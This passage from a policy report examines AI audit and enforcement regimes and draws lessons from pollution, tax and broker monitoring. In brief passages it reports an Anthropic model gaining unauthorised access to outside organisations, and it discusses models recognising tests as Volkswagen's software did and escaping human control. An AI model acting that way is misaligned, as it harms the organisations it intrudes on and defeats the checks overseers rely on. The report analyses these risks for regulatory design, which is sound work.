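The department mostly waited for complaints, but these often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never got to the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because it was missing most complaints and perhaps most breaches.

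Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will route complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their software. Citing limited resources, it refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about, and it did not commit to investigating all 17 potential problems.

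### Would better tools have helped?

| Problem in New York | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' race or sex is often unknown | Measurement | Better data, and a range instead of a single ratio |
| Auditors test scores at the median | Legal design | Test at the score the employer actually uses |
| Employers judge whether the law covers them | Legal design | Cover any software that scores or ranks candidates |
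| Nobody holds a full set of audits | Legal design | A public register run by the city |
| Reviewers missed likely breaches | Staffing and management | Trained reviewers who follow the written procedure |
| Complaints went astray | Management | Clear instructions for hotline staff |

Only the first problem is mainly a shortage of tools. Software could also check the arithmetic in published audits, 54% of which contain an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. But a program that detected hiring software on an employer's website could not show how much weight managers gave the software's scores, which determines whether the law applies.

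The city had written an enforcement workbook for these reviews and had technical experts in another department, but it used neither. The Comptroller's reviewers found far more when they reviewed the same published audits.

New York is now testing whether a lack of staff was the main constraint. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new data division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. If penalties under Local Law 144 become common without a change to its text, too little staff and effort was probably the bigger obstacle. If they remain rare, the employers' discretion is the likelier explanation.

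### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's comparable duties for hiring software and most other high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies the law needs. The European standards organisations had missed their 2025 deadline for writing the standards. The standards matter because the Act's duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy for a given kind of system.

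Late standards can explain only part of the postponement, because companies don't have to use them. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply; otherwise it has to show that it complies. Without standards, compliance is therefore more expensive and less certain, but still possible. The Act also lets the Commission write substitute specifications if the standards organisations fail to deliver.

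The shortage of testing bodies explains even less for hiring software, because its developers may assess their own systems. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need one under other laws. So even when the EU rules begin, an employer in Paris may use hiring software without the outside audit that an employer in New York would need.

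Politics also played a part. The heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a pause in July 2025, and the Commission presented the delay as part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of regulation. The Commission had first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but the final law uses fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The missing standards were probably a real reason for the delay, but lawmakers could have responded in other ways.

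### What the AI Office has done since August

The EU did not postpone its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers in August, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The office asked the developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked about copyright and transparency especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

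Before August, the office's approach was very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers in the EU. Since then, the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing. The channels could matter a lot for an office with few staff, if it handles reports better than New York's hotline did.

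Some of the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the material insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

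Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act governs models that companies place on the EU market, while the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If the Act does not cover such models, the office may have no right to inspect some of the riskiest systems, however good its tools are.

In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As far as is publicly known, the office had not fined anyone or restricted a model by early December, so there is no evidence yet on whether the powers change what developers do. Four months is too short to call the lack of fines or restrictions a failure, since the office has to read the answers before it can act on them.

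### The White House Accord

The United States has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The White House was still considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

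According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company must now hire an auditor by 31 December and set up an internal safety team. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board reviews also have January dates.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend January studying the company, but cannot check whether it meets the standards until they are written. It is also unclear whether the standards will cover the models themselves, for example by limiting how much help they can give with a cyberattack, or only the company's procedures.

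California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is much narrower on auditing but has legal force. Before releasing a new frontier model, the largest AI developers must publish a report that includes the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law does not require them to hire an auditor, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

| | Local Law 144 | White House Accord | SB 53 |
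|---|---|---|---|
| Outside examination | Required every year | Promised | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it |
| Criteria | Impact ratios, with no minimum | Control standards due in January 2027 | Developer's own safety framework |
| Deadline for finishing | Within a year before the software's use | None announced | Before release, for the disclosure |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | No duty announced | Report on the developer's website |
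| Penalty | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The disclosure rule in SB 53 has one advantage over Local Law 144. A large developer cannot easily claim that its new model is outside the law, because the law sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. A missing report therefore gives the state's attorney general good evidence of a breach, while New York City cannot infer a breach from a missing audit, even though its audit duty is stricter. A law that required audits of frontier developers and used thresholds like California's to decide who is covered would avoid the problem that Wright and colleagues found.

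The accord could still have some effect without penalties, because all six companies have publicly promised to hire an auditor by the same date, and any that fails to do so will be easy to identify. But if the audits stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company hired a demanding auditor.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditors?

In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the employer or the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the employer. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Employers may have kept failed audits private, so readers can't tell whether the firm ever failed a tool.

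The same problem could be worse in frontier AI, where the accord has six companies and there are very few qualified auditors. An auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. Even METR, which took no payment for its work at OpenAI, worried that companies might stop inviting investigators in. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that such changes can make auditors more honest. The public body would need enough expertise to match auditors to companies, and New York's experience shows that it may not have it.

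Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that governments or professional bodies formally evaluate AI auditors and perhaps accredit them. An accrediting body could test auditors' skills, examine who pays them, re-examine some of their audits and ban those that do bad work. It would not have to repeat every audit. If a firm does 20 audits a year, five of them badly, and the body re-examines three at random, it has about a 60% chance of picking at least one bad audit. The New York Comptroller's review shows that a second look can find a lot, even without access to the software.

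As in frontier AI, some of the people asking for changes to the audit rules for hiring software could profit from those changes. Gerchick and colleagues note that firms that carry out Local Law 144 audits have proposed changes to the city's requirements. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the New York collection. They end their account of the Comptroller's findings by inviting employers to contact the firm. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake in the rules, such as the Comptroller's reviewers, who also wanted stronger enforcement.

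Accreditation would work best for tests with settled methods. An accrediting body could easily establish that an auditor had invented applicants' scores or miscalculated an impact ratio. It would find it harder to assess an auditor's conclusion that a frontier model was unlikely to escape its developer's control because, as Cotra pointed out, there is no settled way to measure that. It could check that the auditor was independent and had seen the evidence, but not yet whether the conclusion was right.

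## What do other industries show about monitoring technology and compliance?

The strongest evidence on how to pay and check auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. As under New York's hiring law, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

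### Changing who pays the auditor

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year randomised trial on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed a private audit. About half kept the old system. For the others, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
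- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. So some auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when engineers measured the particles at these plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

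The pattern was similar across all eight pollutants in the study. These are the approximate results near the end of the trial:

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: engineers | Reform: auditors | Reform: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Only just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Auditors under the old system hid about two-thirds of the violations, since 44% of readings should have shown one and only about 15% did. The reform reduced the gap between the violation rates reported by auditors and engineers from 29 percentage points to 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the reform, so it can't have worked only by attracting more honest firms.

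Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group about six months after the last audits. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

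Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reporting. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit, and the reform did not clearly change this. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers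 might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Taking the data out of officials' hands

In Gujarat, people still took and reported the measurements, whereas China automated the reporting. Previously, local Chinese officials collected the readings and sent them to the central government without outside validation, and they had career reasons to report clean air. Under the new system, monitoring stations send their readings directly to the central government in real time, and an alert goes off automatically if readings from nearby stations are inconsistent.

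*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examined 654 stations in 123 cities that made the switch, mostly by deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014. When cities switched, reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before, so the old reports had evidently been too low. Reported levels stayed higher for at least a year.

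The size of the jump matched officials' incentives. It tended to be larger in more polluted cities, where honest figures would have been more embarrassing, and smaller in richer ones. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had less reason to alter the figures for these two gases, because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time.

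This is good evidence that automation made reports more honest, but the study did not test whether it made the air cleaner. Its other main finding was that online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, though the government was publicising air pollution more at the time. The data also has gaps, because 49 cities stopped reporting PM10 for more than two months before their new systems started.

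Automation also protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it, so people can still alter what the instrument measures. Chinese media have reported cruder tricks of this kind, such as spraying water in front of a monitor. A meter on an AI chip could have the same weakness, because it might count every operation correctly while the developer ran a forbidden job on chips without meters.

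### What a published timetable invites

In the United States, many air monitors ran only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the calendar in advance. According to *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), running a site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. A random schedule would have cost more to administer, because technicians have to visit the sites to handle the filters.

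Zou used 13 years of satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near sites that were monitored every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air was clean. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap at six-day sites disappeared when the monitor closed. Weather and the working week don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain unless somebody was responding to the schedule.

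Even a small gap between monitored and unmonitored days can matter near a legal limit. Suppose a county has 15.9 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on five unmonitored days and 7% less, or 14.8, on the monitored day. Its true average is 15.7, which breaks the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study, but it passes because its official average, which counts only the monitored day, is 14.8.

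Local governments may have helped arrange this. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and may find it easier to shift production. But the satellite measured the whole column of air over an area at about 10:30 a.m., so the study could not identify which factories cut their emissions.

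The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) partly supports Zou's conclusion. It estimated that fine-particle pollution from 2014 to 2020 was about 9% higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off. Its result for the six-day schedule was inconclusive. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support these findings, but it stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024.

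The review also found pollution about 4% higher when monitors that should have run every day were off. A local agency could produce this pattern by scheduling maintenance on days when it expects bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a method for detecting such shutdowns. The inspectors did not find improper conduct at any particular site, and dirty air or bad weather might sometimes disable a monitor.

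The EPA already had some warning of this. In 2022 its staff found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors were more likely to have missing data on high-pollution days. By June 2024 the agency still had no tool to screen for such sites routinely, and its ordinary audits were very unlikely to find them. In one California district, EPA auditors closely examined about 20 data points, while the inspectors estimated that the district had submitted around 446,000 for fine particles alone.

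Seeing a monitor's readings can help a polluter as much as knowing the monitoring schedule. Texas gave one company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a news organisation reported allegations that the company used the data to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after a complaint. An AI developer that could see an outside monitor's scores in real time could likewise adjust its system until the alarms stopped, without fixing the problem.

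### A car that recognised the test

Zou compares the American air data with the Volkswagen scandal. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but not on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

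Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Repeating the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars would only have confirmed the false result. Regulators needed a measurement under conditions that the software did not recognise. Auditors need the same for AI models that can detect when they are being tested, but their task is harder because a model may use clues that its own developer doesn't know about. Volkswagen's software used a fixed rule written by engineers, and any ordinary road journey was enough to get around it.

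### Records that two companies hold

Tax authorities have an advantage that pollution regulators lack, because every sale has a buyer who may also keep a record. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a company owes the tax on its sales minus the tax it paid on its purchases. At Peru's rate of 18%, a company with sales of 100,000 soles and purchases of 60,000 owes 7,200. If it hides 20,000 of its sales, it owes half as much. But its customers want to report those purchases to reduce their own tax, so their records may not match the company's.

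Peruvian companies issued more than 300 million invoices a year, far too many for officials to compare on paper. Starting in 2014, the government gradually required companies to use electronic invoices, which go to the tax authority automatically. In *Digitalization to improve tax compliance*, Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022) followed about 53,000 companies and compared those already required to use electronic invoices with those whose deadlines had not yet arrived.

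In the first year, companies under the requirement reported 7.4% more taxable sales and 8.2% more VAT owed. The tax authority had not significantly changed how it audited companies, so many probably reported more honestly because they thought they would be easier to catch. The effect came mainly from small and medium-sized companies. Large companies, which already faced closer scrutiny, showed no significant increase in VAT owed.

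The government did not immediately receive all this extra tax, partly because companies could use up tax credits from earlier years. Average VAT payments rose by an estimated 5.4% in the first year, which was not statistically significant. By the fourth quarter after the deadline, the increase had reached 13%, which was statistically significant.

The study has important limits. Peru assigned deadlines mainly by companies' size and tax record, not at random. The main sample leaves out companies that closed, and closures increased after the government announced the requirement. Some of these companies may have been unable to afford the new system, while others may have depended on evasion. Some of the extra sales may also have been real, since employment at the companies rose by 1.6%.

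Results from other countries depend heavily on what the tax authority did with the data. *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,897 companies in Rwanda from 2012 to 2019. Electronic invoicing increased VAT payments, mostly because it made tax audits more effective. Audits led to significantly higher payments only at companies that used the system. The sample included only companies that filed every year, so it provides little evidence about those that closed or went underground.

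Rwanda's system received invoices in real time but did not fill in companies' tax returns. A company could still overstate its purchases, and only a cross-check or an audit would reveal it. Kotsogiannis and colleagues cite research on Ethiopia in which revenue rose but companies also inflated their expenses. They also cite a 2011 cross-country study by Casey and Castro, which found that electronic invoicing alone generally did not significantly increase VAT revenue. The reasons included too little capacity to run the systems properly and poor links to auditors' systems.

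Evidence from Uganda gives a rough idea of what enforcement can add to an electronic invoicing rule. *The Panopticon Taxman* compares companies that faced stricter enforcement of the rule with other companies. Those under stricter enforcement cut the purchases they reported by 43% and reported nearly 150% more VAT owed. These effects are far larger than Peru's, but the Peruvian study estimated the effect of introducing the requirement, while the Ugandan study estimated the effect of enforcing it more strictly on a particular group of companies.

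### Conditions for effective monitoring

No study here tested one condition at a time, but together they suggest what an AI regulator should look for.

**The record should be hard to tamper with.** Automation helped in China because it took the data out of local officials' control. Giving the same officials better record-keeping software would probably have changed little. An AI company that installs an automatic monitor but can edit its logs is closer to the old Chinese system than to the new one. The model itself may also need to be locked out of the logs, as the OpenAI cases showed.

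**Checks should be unpredictable, but they don't have to be frequent.** If a regulator monitors every sixth day on a known schedule, a factory can avoid being caught by polluting heavily only on the other days. If each day instead has an independent one-in-six chance of being monitored, a factory that pollutes heavily on ten days has an 84% chance of being checked on at least one of them. Random checks therefore deter much more with about the same number of readings, although irregular visits cost more to organise.

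**The monitored company should not control the auditor's income.** In Gujarat, auditors were paid independently and their work was re-checked, and each measure probably depended on the other. Duflo and colleagues argue that unsupervised auditors could have kept the higher fees without doing better work, or taken side payments from plants. A common fund for AI audits would therefore do more good if someone also re-checked some of the auditors' work.

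**A bad result should lead to a penalty.** Before the Gujarat trial, the regulator trusted the audits so little that its reviews were mostly a formality. Better information changed behaviour most at plants the regulator was already willing to shut down. The penalty also affects how much a company improves. If the regulator acted harshly only at ten times the limit, a plant at twice the limit had little reason to spend money getting under it.

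### Where the comparison with AI fails

All these systems measured something with an agreed unit. Two laboratories can measure the particles in a chimney and expect similar results, and a sale has a price. The auditors' bonuses in Gujarat depended on having such a unit, because the researchers based them on the difference between each auditor's readings and the engineers' readings.

An AI regulator could use the same method for a developer's total compute, the location of its chips or the impact ratio of hiring software. It could also repeat a fixed set of dangerous requests and count how many a model refuses. But there is no comparable unit of measurement for the harm done by a persuasive falsehood, or for the risk of a model escaping human control, which Cotra said nobody has a settled way to measure. Honest auditors may disagree about these harms and risks, so disagreement would not be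 evidence of cheating. Paying auditors to agree could make the audits worse, because each would have a reason to predict the other's opinion instead of giving its own.

AI regulators also often lack a second source of evidence. In China and the United States, researchers could compare official reports with satellite data that local officials could not alter. Electricity use can provide a rough check on a large training run, but outsiders have no comparable way to check how a model behaves on a company's private computers.

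Gujarat also had enough plants (473) and audit firms (more than 30) for random assignment and statistical comparison, whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI. An auditor needs weeks or months to learn how one of these companies works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields where getting to know a client is expensive. They also note that reputation may discipline auditors better in a market with few firms, but given recent American experience, they doubt that it is enough without oversight.

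Random checks work best as a deterrent against harms that build up over many small breaches. An inspector will eventually visit a plant that pollutes every day, and each day's pollution usually does limited harm. If an AI rule is meant to prevent a single catastrophic release or theft, randomly checking 20% of cases leaves an 80% chance of missing it. To address that risk, the regulator needs to check every release before it happens, an approach that neither the pollution studies nor the tax studies tested.

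## Does compliance technology favour large firms?

Checking every model before release would cost a developer more than occasional random checks. Much of that cost would be the same for any developer, because a company that must keep secure logs, run standard tests and pass a yearly audit needs roughly the same systems whether it has a thousand customers or ten million. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 20% of revenue at a firm earning $10 million and 0.2% at a firm earning $1 billion. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small firm's $1 million profit becomes a $1 million loss, while the large firm still makes $98 million.

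Some compliance costs grow with a service's use, such as the cost of paying people to review flagged conversations. But compliance technology, such as the RegTech that banks use, often replaces such staff with systems that are expensive to install but cheap to extend. This should favour large firms, unless small ones can rent the same systems and pay according to use.

If small firms close or sell themselves to larger rivals as a result, the market becomes more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200.

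### What American brokers spent, and what they got back

The best evidence on compliance technology comes from a change to the rules for American stockbrokers. After several large frauds and the collapse of the broker MF Global, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its rules for brokers that hold customers' money and securities. From 2014, managers at these brokers had to state that the firm had reliable controls for keeping enough liquid capital and separating customers' assets from its own. Many of these brokers had old in-house systems that could not easily produce the evidence their auditors needed.

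The new requirement applied only to brokers that hold customers' assets, about 5% of American brokers. The rest pass those assets on to another firm. *RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2024) compares the two groups from 2010 to 2017. Affected brokers that had no central record-keeping software before the change became 16 percentage points more likely to install it. Affected brokers also added about 19% more servers and hired more technical staff.

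| Change at affected brokers, compared with others | All | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT budget | +24% | +4%, could be chance | +29% |
| Annual profit, as a share of the firm's earlier capital | −14 points | About zero | −21 points |

"Large" here means firms in the top tenth by number of employees, and "small" means all others. The 14-point drop is about a third of the average profit in the sample, though the rule did not cover most of the brokers in that average. The estimate for small firms' profits is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

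The new systems also helped with problems the rule did not address. The share of affected brokers that received a customer complaint in a given year fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with other brokers, and the share with misconduct reported by customers fell by 3.6 points. Typical complaints concern unsuitable advice or excessive trading. A manager with all the firm's records in one system can compare an adviser's emails with the trades that followed, and can still use the same records for compliance.

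A made-up example shows why brokers had not bought these systems earlier. Suppose a record-keeping system costs $500,000, software that uses it to spot bad advice costs another $50,000, and catching bad advice saves the firm $100,000. The firm would not spend $550,000 to save $100,000. Once the rule requires it to buy the record-keeping system, the extra software is worth buying, because it costs $50,000 and saves $100,000. The firm is still $450,000 worse off than before the rule.

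In the real figures, the increase in small brokers' IT budgets was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. This leaves out any benefit to their reputation, which would have to be very large to close the gap. A large broker can spread the cost of the same system over many more advisers and customers, and has more data to spot problems.

Complaints might also have fallen because regulators were watching these brokers more closely. Charoenwong and colleagues checked this in several ways and found, for example, that among brokers serving ordinary investors, complaints from customers fell but complaints from regulators did not. They still could not rule out that attention from regulators or auditors had some effect.

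The market also became more concentrated. In 2014, larger brokers with good technology became about twice as likely to buy another firm, while larger brokers with poor technology made slightly fewer acquisitions. In counties where affected brokers employed an above-average share of the industry's staff, the HHI among those brokers rose by about 293 points, compared with an average of 3,468. A merger between two firms with 12% of the market each would have a similar effect. The number of affected brokers in these counties fell by about 7%, while concentration among unaffected brokers did not change.

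The study therefore supports each step of the fixed-cost argument. It does not show whether customers were worse off, since they may have gained more from fewer complaints and safer assets than they lost from having fewer brokers to choose from.

### Why websites kept Google

Rules can also favour large firms through their customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of them receive data about visitors. The easiest way for a website to reduce its legal risk was to use fewer vendors.

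Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration among vendors, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising, which regulators had criticised most, it rose by 25%.

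Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the HHI would have fallen by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among social media vendors, websites that made the same kind of choice kept Facebook's 87% of the time. Both companies lost customers, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more. The share of the websites using Facebook's vendors, for example, fell from about 50% to 45%.

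Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that shared legal responsibility may favour large vendors. A website can be held partly responsible for what its vendors do with personal data, so it has a reason to choose a vendor with enough lawyers and money to deal with a legal challenge. A small vendor could comply perfectly and still lose the customer, because the website cannot easily check its compliance.

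Their own data, which covers more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, shows changes in the same direction, but much smaller ones. Google's share of the whole market rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost 1.1 in video and audio players. The changes may be smaller partly because the main dataset recorded what websites showed to a computer in California, and the law does not cover non-EU visitors to non-EU websites. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect in advertising and analytics fairly well, but leaves its size uncertain.

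The overall effect also faded. By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and their overall concentration had returned to about their starting levels, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. The reason is unclear. Websites had been adding vendors for years and may have continued to do so. Johnson and colleagues had only one set of observations from before the law took effect and no comparable group of websites unaffected by it, so their estimate for the first week is more reliable than the later ones.

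Weak enforcement may be another reason. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and Johnson and colleagues date the first GDPR penalties on websites for their cookie practices to December 2020. Websites may have gone back to smaller vendors once the risk of a fine looked low. If so, better enforcement would have protected privacy more and also prolonged Google's advantage.

Other research on the GDPR is mostly consistent with this. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, found that most studies, though not all, documented harm to firms, including to competition. It also found some real improvements in privacy.

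### What the EU AI Act might cost

For AI there are only forecasts of compliance costs, and most of those for the EU AI Act are based on one source, the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). The study, which the European Commission ordered before proposing the law, estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system.

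Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, turned this into a much larger figure. It also put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all investment in AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Even that is too high if companies already do some of what the law requires, such as testing their systems for accuracy.

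The figure for small firms is more reliable. It depends mainly on the cost of a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. CEPS estimated that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it misleading to count this cost, because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures.

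Whatever quality management systems cost the economy as a whole, they could still affect competition, because the companies without one are likely to be new and small. At the upper estimate, a start-up with revenue of €2 million would spend about 20% of it on the system in the first year. An established medical device maker would already have most of the procedures. A company can also reuse its system for later products, so one with ten high-risk products would pay about €33,000 per product to set it up, while a start-up with one product would pay the full €330,000.

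Later estimates for small firms are of a similar size, though they count different things. The consultancy Intellera (2022) modelled the cost for a small firm at about €300,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article from the industry's side, cites figures from the German AI Association of €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, so it has a reason to choose high figures. Many of these companies would not need outside certification because they could assess their own systems.

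Costs look very different for developers of the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost per model of complying with a strict draft of the law, including internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

| Training compute (operations) | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
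|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model costs 33 times as much as the smallest, but its compliance costs are only 1.7 times as high. The Future Society therefore found that compliance costs are mostly fixed, which favours the biggest developers, but are too small to matter much to any company that can afford to train such a model.

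These are rough figures from an organisation that wanted stricter rules, and they are based on a text that lawmakers later changed. Some of the costs look too low. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about €138,000, while METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its six-day investigation at OpenAI. But even if compliance cost ten times as much as estimated, it would add only about 4% to the investment in a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations it would add about 13%, which could discourage some smaller developers.

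Cheaper chips would also raise the share, because they would lower the cost of training but not of lawyers or evaluators. If hardware and energy costs fell by 90%, the Future Society's estimate for 10<sup>25</sup> operations would rise from 0.42% to about 1.6%.

### Who has to comply

Small firms that a law exempts do not bear the fixed costs of compliance, so whether compliance technology favours large firms depends heavily on how the law decides which firms to cover.

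| Rule | What decides who must comply | When a new company is affected |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | The system's use, such as hiring | From its first high-risk product |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | When it trains a very large model |
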